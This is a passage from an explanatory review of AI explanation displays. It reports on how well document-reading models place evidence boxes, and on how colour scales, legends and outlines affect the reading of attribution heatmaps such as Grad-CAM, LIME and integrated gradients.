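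To find the reference boxes, the researchers had a strong model collect the elements that support each answer. They then covered these elements one at a time and labelled an element "crucial" if a strong model could no longer answer correctly without it.

Another model judged each answer on a scale from 0 to 5. A response counted as fully correct if the answer scored at least 4 and the evidence passed one of two tests. Either the boxes matched at least 60% of the crucial elements, with an IoU of 0.5 or more, or the judge rated the evidence at least 4 for relevance. The second test gives credit for a passage that supports the answer but isn't among the crucial elements.

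| Model | Average mark for the answer, out of 100 | Answer and evidence both correct | Crucial elements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% | 11.3% |

The first three models gave almost equally good answers, but the quality of their evidence differed greatly. So a user who trusts a model's answers can't assume that its boxes are equally reliable. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

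Subtracting one of the first two columns from the other doesn't give the exact rate of attribution hallucination, because one is an average mark and the other is a share of questions. Boxes on the wrong page or around the wrong element accounted for 35% to 52% of all failures, and boxes with imprecise edges for only 1% to 5%, so the difference between the columns isn't mainly due to clumsy drawing. The remaining failures were wrong answers. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B got full marks for its answer, but the areas it had boxed were blank or showed only part of the evidence.

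Liu and colleagues calculated the rate directly, as the share of correct answers that lack adequate evidence. They used 719 of the questions and six models whose weights anyone can download. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote coordinates, it answered about 90 of every 100 questions correctly but gave adequate evidence for only 16 of those 90. The other 74, or about 82% of its correct answers, lacked adequate evidence. This was the lowest rate of the six models, and the highest was 97%.

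When the researchers had the same models quote their evidence instead, the rates fell to between 39% and 65%. Recall, the share of necessary elements that the boxes matched, rose from at most 8% to between 26% and 47%. Answer quality hardly changed for five of the six models, but fell by 6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, mainly on questions that needed calculations.

### Did the model use the wrong passage?

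The improvement with quotations shows that much of the problem lay in writing coordinates, although the word "hallucination" suggests that the model made up its support. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, boxed something on the right page for 30.7% of the necessary elements, but its box reached an IoU of even 0.1 for only 5.8%. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B wrote a usable box in only a third of its responses. In the others, it usually named a page, a section or a table instead.

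So a model may read the right passage but fail to give its position on the page, or it may answer from its training and have no passage to cite. A reader can't tell from a misplaced box which of these happened. Ma and colleagues removed questions that one model could answer without the documents, but other models may have been able to answer some of the remaining questions that way.

Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview found 68.9% of the crucial elements in single documents by writing coordinates, so the method can work. Training on reliable boxes probably helps, but some training data is unreliable. De Grandis and colleagues checked 100 examples from an earlier, automatically generated dataset and found the wrong box in 23.

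A correct box is also weaker evidence about the model than it seems. To find which part of their system caused the improvement, Liu and colleagues tried several other ways of choosing the same number of blocks or fewer. In one, they moved each box the model had written to the best-matching block on the same page. In two others, they ignored the quotations and searched for blocks similar to the question, either alone or combined with the model's answer.

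| How the software chose the boxes | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates from the model | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| Coordinates moved to the nearest block | 9.8% | 22.9% | 6.5% |
| Search with the question | 27.1% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Search with the question and the answer | 38.4% | 40.5% | 41.8% |
| Quotations from the model | 39.9% | 44.5% | 29.9% |

The percentages measure recall. Searching with the question and the answer did nearly as well as the quotations for three of the six models and better for the other three. Software can therefore often find the right evidence for an answer without information about which passage the model used. If a system searches for evidence after writing the answer, even a perfectly placed box may show only that the document supports the answer.

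The researchers read this result more favourably, arguing that the wording of the model's answer carries information about where the evidence is. The quotations also led to some necessary elements that the search with question and answer had missed. The two readings are compatible, because the wording of an answer can point to a passage without showing that the model relied on it.

Recall can also improve simply because a system draws more boxes. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B to give better quotations, rewarding it for correct answers with relevant and complete evidence. Recall rose from 39.9% to 51.3%, but the average number of boxes per answer rose from 2.1 to 4.6, and the share of boxes that matched a reference region fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When the researchers kept only as many boxes as before the training, the gain in recall disappeared. A judge model rated the evidence as more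 relevant after the training, so the additional boxes weren't all irrelevant, but they give the reader more to check.

### Do the boxes help people catch wrong answers?

Few experiments seem to test how boxes affect whether readers believe an answer. The 2026 papers in this section measure how well boxes match a reference or use another model to evaluate them. People checked some of the data, but none of the main experiments asked readers to decide whether to believe an answer with or without its box.

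The rate of attribution hallucination also doesn't show how likely an answer is to be right when its box is in the right place, because it is calculated only from correct answers. The DocAttriBench results allow a rough estimate. If the correctness of the box and the answer were unrelated, the share of responses with both correct would be the share with a correct box multiplied by the share with a correct answer. The table shows this calculation for Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of the models that hadn't been trained specifically to locate evidence.

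| Source of the questions | Answer correct | Box correct | Both correct, if unrelated | Both correct, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 72.9% | 41.8% | 30.5% | 29.3% |
| VisualMRC (web pages) | 68.2% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 36.6% |
| SlideVQA (slides) | 73.2% | 30.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| LongDocURL (pages from long documents) | 51.6% | 47.4% | 24.5% | 24.9% |

For the other three sources, the last two columns also differ by less than two percentage points. So in this test, answers with a correct box were right about as often as answers with a wrong box. The estimate is rough, because the first two columns allow partial credit and the software compared answers by their wording. The model also had only one page to search, so it was unlikely to answer from the wrong page.

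In longer documents, the quality of the answer and the quality of the evidence may be more closely related. Ma and colleagues found that answers tended to get better marks as the evidence improved, except where the evidence was very poor. When they gave four models only the pages with the evidence instead of the whole document, the average mark for answers rose by 2 to 5 points.

Still, a sensibly placed box seems to be a weak reason to believe an answer. The reader learns more by comparing what is inside the box with the answer. A wrong box can at least prompt the reader to search the document, although with some models, treating a wrong box as a warning would mean doubting most of the correct answers too.

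It is unclear whether people make this comparison. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians shown boxes were no better at rejecting wrong advice than those shown example images, but they depended less on the boxes than someone reading a long contract would.

An experiment could give people the same correct and incorrect answers with a well-placed box, a misplaced box or no box, and measure how many errors they catch and how long they take. It would also have to vary box size. The most informative cases would be answers like "Obama", where the box contains a real number from the right chart and the evidence against the answer is just outside it.

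## Choosing colours, legends and marks

Most of the research that could guide the colours, outlines and accompanying text of heatmaps and evidence boxes comes from people who study maps and scientific figures, and very little of it used explanations of AI outputs. The findings probably carry over to some extent, because heatmaps use the same colour scales as weather maps. But people reading a weather map know what temperature is and usually have a legend, which may not be true of people reading a heatmap.

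### Rainbow scales

Many heatmaps run from blue through green and yellow to red. People can easily sort grey cards from dark to light, but to sort cards in these colours they have to remember the order of the rainbow. A reader who sees green next to yellow on a heatmap has to remember the same order to tell which colour marks the higher value.

The steps between the colours are also uneven. In jet, a common rainbow scale, scores of 0.45 and 0.55 are both green, while scores of 0.60 and 0.70 are yellow-green and orange. Both pairs are 0.10 apart, but a border seems to appear only between the second pair. Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020) calculate in *The misuse of colour in science communication* that such steps can distort a picture by more than 7% of the range of the data. This figure comes from a formula for how different two colours look, not from measuring readers' mistakes.

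Yellow is the brightest colour in the rainbow scale and attracts the eye most, but it marks scores between the middle and the top. On a Grad-CAM map, the yellow ring around a red spot may therefore stand out more than the spot itself. Crameri and colleagues recommend scales such as viridis or batlow, whose lightness changes steadily from one end to the other. They also reject Turbo, Google's improved rainbow, because its lightness still changes unevenly.

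*Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* (2023) points out that scientists keep using rainbow scales to pick out specific values and overall patterns, and argues that a designer can build one without the uneven steps. Placing distinct hues at key values helps readers find those values. That is a good argument for using a rainbow on a temperature map, where someone may want to know which areas are above 30 degrees. It is much weaker for a normalised heatmap without a colour bar, because readers can't read values off it. None of this work tested rainbow scales on explanations.

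### Where zero belongs

As the rent example showed, signed scores need a diverging scale with its neutral colour at zero, which is also standard advice for scientific figures. Even with zero in the right place, software can distort the picture if it scales positive and negative scores separately.

Suppose a dog scores +8, a lawn 0 and a cat −2 in a map for "dog". The table shows each score's position on a blue-white-red scale that runs from −1 (deepest blue) through 0 (white) to 1 (deepest red).

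| Scaling | Dog | Lawn | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score to highest | 1 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Positive and negative scores separately | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both signs by the largest score, ignoring its sign | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

With the first method, the lawn looks like evidence against "dog". With separate scaling, the lawn is correctly white, but the cat looks as influential as the dog. Only the last method shows that the cat counted a quarter as much as the dog, but it makes weak negative areas very pale, so a reader may miss them.

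### Dark, opaque and bright

People also expect a particular end of a colour scale to mean "more". Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues (2019) studied these expectations in *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations*, using invented data about alien animals so that nobody would already associate the subject with certain colours. Participants saw a coloured grid with a legend and reported whether there had been more sightings early or late in the day. The legend always gave the answer, so the researchers measured speed, assuming that people respond faster when a legend matches what they expect.

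People generally responded faster when darker colours stood for larger amounts, on both white and black backgrounds. The background mattered only if the colours seemed to vary in opacity, as when a scale fades from solid blue into the background. People then also expected more opaque colours to mean larger amounts. The two expectations agree on a white background, where the most opaque colour is also the darkest, but on a black background the most opaque colour is the lightest, and the expectation about opacity could cancel or even outweigh the one about darkness.

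A 2026 study by Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss, summarised in Schloss Lab's *New Publication*, found that people also expect more saturated colours to mean more, and that differences in opacity affect readers even when lightness hardly changes. *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were also faster when the legend had "greater" at the top. As its title indicates, such details matter more when people are doing something else at the same time, as radiologists often are. But associations with the subject can override the preference for dark colours. *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics* (2023) gives the example of light yellow for sunshine.

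Many heatmaps use the brightest colour for the highest score. Viridis, for instance, normally runs from dark purple to bright yellow. Without a legend, a reader may well mistake the dark areas for the important ones. A standard overlay has the same opacity everywhere, so opacity doesn't show which areas matter either.

A designer could instead make the overlay fully transparent at zero and more opaque as the score rises. On a light photograph, a dark colour would meet both expectations. On a mostly black X-ray, a bright colour would meet only the expectation about opacity. But the overlay would hide the image most where the score is highest, which is probably where the reader most wants to look. Schloss and colleagues used plain backgrounds, but a photograph has light and dark areas side by side, so it's unclear how well their results apply to overlays.

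### Readers who can't tell red from green

According to Crameri and colleagues, about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency. In the most common forms, red and green are hard to tell apart, especially if they are equally light. If a LIME picture uses green for patches that support "dog" and red for patches that count against it, the dog and the cat may look the same colour to these readers. They would probably conclude that the cat's head helped the model find a dog, which is the same mistake that absolute values cause.

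Blue and red, or blue and orange, avoid this problem for most of these readers. But the two ends of a diverging scale are usually equally dark, so no one can tell positive areas from negative ones in a black-and-white printout. A plus or minus printed on each area would still be readable, but this is practical only when there are few areas.

Cividis, from *Optimizing colormaps with consideration for color vision deficiency*, is one of the colour scales designed for readers with colour-vision deficiency. It runs from dark blue to yellow and looks almost the same with and without a red-green deficiency. The heatmap study by Labarta and colleagues, in which people were right only 51% of the time, included cividis and is one of the few direct tests of colour scales on explanations.

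Labarta and colleagues recruited 455 participants online in March 2025. Of these, 78 reported a visual impairment, including 55 who said they were colour-blind and 23 who reported low vision or another impairment. Each participant saw 16 pictures with heatmaps from one attribution method. Some heatmaps used Cividis, and others used a blue-to-red scale, either blue-white-red or Coolwarm. For every picture, participants judged whether the model was right and rated their confidence, mental effort and efficiency.

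Neither the colour scale nor visual impairment made a significant difference to accuracy. This is to be expected when almost everyone is close to guessing, because a clearer picture can't help people who don't know what to conclude from it. However, people with an impairment rated themselves as less confident and less efficient, and rated the task as harder. The next table shows the size of these gaps, where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means that everyone without an impairment gave a better rating than everyone with one.

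| Colour scale | Gap in confidence | Gap in effort | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white-red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

A gap of 0.30 in confidence means that if we pick one person from each group at random, the one without an impairment is the more confident of the two about 65% of the time, leaving ties aside. With Cividis, the figure rises to 73%. Labarta and colleagues conclude that Cividis, which was designed for accessibility, widened the gap.

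The second conclusion is doubtful. The paper gives the same group sizes, 377 and 78, for all three scales. But for confidence and effort, the larger gaps with Cividis and Coolwarm are less statistically significant than the smaller gaps with blue-white-red. With the same group sizes, the larger gaps should be more significant, so some of the published figures are probably wrong. The share of colour-blind participants, 12%, is also higher than one would expect even in an all-male group, and the researchers relied on self-reports.

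Cividis may also have failed to help for other reasons. It has no neutral midpoint, so zero doesn't stand out on a map with positive and negative scores. Its brightest colour normally marks the highest score, which goes against the expectation that dark means more. The study didn't include a red-green scale, so it can't show whether replacing one would help colour-blind readers. There is still a strong case for avoiding red and green, based on how colour vision works.

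### What to write in a legend

Even well-chosen colours and marks can leave the reader guessing what they stand for. Crameri and colleagues compare a figure without a colour bar to a graph without axis labels. For explanations, a colour bar alone isn't enough, because a deep red labelled "0.8" could be an attribution score, an activation or a detector's confidence.

A legend for a heatmap should name the output it explains and the quantity behind the colours. It should also cover the sign, what an uncoloured area means, and whether the same colour means the same thing in other pictures. For the LIME example with a dog and a cat, it could read:

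> The colours show each area's estimated influence on the output "dog", which had a probability of 65%. Red areas raised this probability and blue areas lowered it, compared with painting them grey. In every picture, the deepest colours stand for a change of 50 percentage points or more. Areas without a mark changed the probability by less than 10 points.

A box needs different information, because it has no colour scale and readers may take its size as a sign of confidence. For a question about a company report, the legend could be:

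> The model cited this table as its source for "Sales were €4.2 million in 2024". It wrote its answer first, then the position of the box. Boxes always surround a whole paragraph, table or figure, so a large box doesn't indicate doubt. The model had the complete report, and text outside the box may have influenced the answer or may contradict it.

On a medical scan, the part about unmarked areas should give the detector's cut-off and the findings it can detect.

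Both legends are much longer than the usual "high" and "low", and many people won't read them to the end. An interface could keep the output and the sign visible and show the rest on request. Experiments on maps have tested how to arrange a legend's colours and labels, but apparently nobody has compared what readers conclude from the same explanation with and without a full legend. Even a clear legend may not make up for badly chosen colours. Participants in the planet Sparl study had a legend for every grid, but they were still slower when the legend went against their expectations.

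### Redrawing integrated gradients

In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) redesigned pictures of integrated gradients and asked doctors to compare the versions. They started from the rule that a pixel with twice the score should be twice as bright.

Making brightness proportional to score, with the highest score at full brightness, works badly because a few pixels have extremely high scores. In a photograph of a fireboat, the 500 highest-scoring pixels held only 7.7% of the total attribution, but the picture showed hardly anything else. Most of the attribution was spread over pixels too dark to see. If we add up the scores from the highest down until we reach 75% of the total, the last pixel has about 1/25 of the highest score. Its brightness is therefore about 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which looks black.

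The researchers therefore clipped the scores at the 99th percentile. The same pixel's score was then about a fifth of the maximum, which gave it a visible brightness of around 50.

The researchers also wanted to make the marked areas tidier and keep the photograph visible. They used standard image-processing steps to fill small holes in the marked areas and remove stray specks. The software then grouped connected pixels, kept the groups with the highest total scores and drew only their borders. The researchers also mention a way to switch between the overlay and the original, but they didn't test one.

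Five ophthalmologists compared the versions on photographs of the retina, which a model had checked for damage caused by diabetes. Each photograph went to two of them, who first made their own diagnosis, then saw two versions of the same scores side by side and chose the one that better supported their diagnosis.

| Comparison | Photographs | Preferred version | Main complaint about the other version |
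|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped or clipped | 87 | Unclipped, about 2 to 1 | It highlighted irrelevant features |
| Clipped or outlined | 51 | Outlined, about 2 to 1 | It was less clear |

The first result is surprising because clipping was meant to be an improvement. In this test, the software clipped the scores at the 95th percentile and removed everything below the 30th, which the researchers think was too aggressive. The doctors complained more often that the unclipped version missed important features, but when it showed the essential ones, they didn't want more. The outlines also missed features more often than the clipped version did. In 31 of the 36 cases where a doctor preferred the clipped version to the outlines, the doctor said the outlines had missed something important. Removing specks may well have removed tiny spots of real damage.

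The researchers never compared outlines with the original unclipped pictures, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. It also measured preferences, and doctors may prefer a picture that agrees with them. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the image that has nothing to do with the disease. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate certain cameras with certain diagnoses. The notch is irrelevant to a doctor but may be the most useful mark in the picture for a developer. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore suggest letting users adjust the clipping with a slider.

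Other comparisons of outlines and fills have mixed results. In the study by Hong and colleagues, trainee radiologists found slightly more with a heatmap and an outline together than with an outline alone. Contour lines did about as well as continuous colour in the study by Zhao and colleagues. An outline leaves the image visible, but it gives everything inside it the same weight and depends on a cut-off.

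A fixed colour scale for all pictures is also untested on heatmaps, but it would restore some of the information that normalisation removes. When Sundararajan and Taly repeated the sanity check with random weights in *A Note about* (2018), the sum of the scores fell towards zero, but the pictures didn't show this because the software had rescaled each one.

### From a rainbow to a readable picture

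The LIME example shows how these choices work together. Suppose the photograph also contains a wall with a weight of zero, and the software fits the jet colour scale to the range from the lowest weight to the highest and applies the colours at half opacity. The redesigned version uses red and blue with a fixed range from −0.5 to +0.5, and leaves out everything between −0.1 and +0.1.

| Area | Weight for "dog" | Default version | Redesigned version |
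|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | +0.30 | 1 (dark red) | 0.6 (fairly strong red, plus sign) |
| Dog's body | +0.10 | 0.6 (yellow-green) | 0.2 (pale red, plus sign) |
| Lawn | +0.05 | 0.5 (green) | No mark |
| Wall | 0 | 0.4 (turquoise) | No mark |
| Fence | −0.05 | 0.3 (light blue) | No mark |
| Cat's head | −0.20 | 0 (dark blue) | −0.4 (medium blue, minus sign) |

In the default version, the wall appears to have a moderate influence and the cat's head appears irrelevant, though the head has the second-largest weight in the picture. Centring a red and blue scale on zero corrects both mistakes, but it leaves only half the scale for each sign, so small differences between positive areas are harder to see.

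The fixed range lets readers compare photographs. The dog's head now gets 60% of full red, and a patch with a weight of +0.03 in another photograph no longer looks as important as the head. The drawback, as with Grad-CAM, is that weak maps look almost blank, and some users may think the software has failed.

Leaving small weights unmarked and making stronger ones more opaque keeps most of the photograph clear and prevents readers from mistaking the colour of the lawn for part of the explanation. But it also hides the small influence of the lawn and the fence. The cut-off makes the dog's body look very different from the lawn, although the body would also have been left unmarked if its weight had been 0.09 instead of 0.10.

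A thin outline with a plus or minus sign helps colour-blind readers and anyone with a black-and-white printout, and makes faint patches harder to miss. The outline also makes the patches look more exact than they are, because LIME drew their borders before running the classifier.

Readers can check what is in a marked area if they have the original photograph beside the picture or a switch that hides the overlay. A second image takes up space and makes people look back and forth, while a switch doesn't work on paper and people may forget to use it. A small screen may have room for only one short line of text. That line should probably give the output and the meaning of the colours, such as "red: for dog, blue: against dog", because without it readers could mistake even the redesigned picture for a map of where the animals are.
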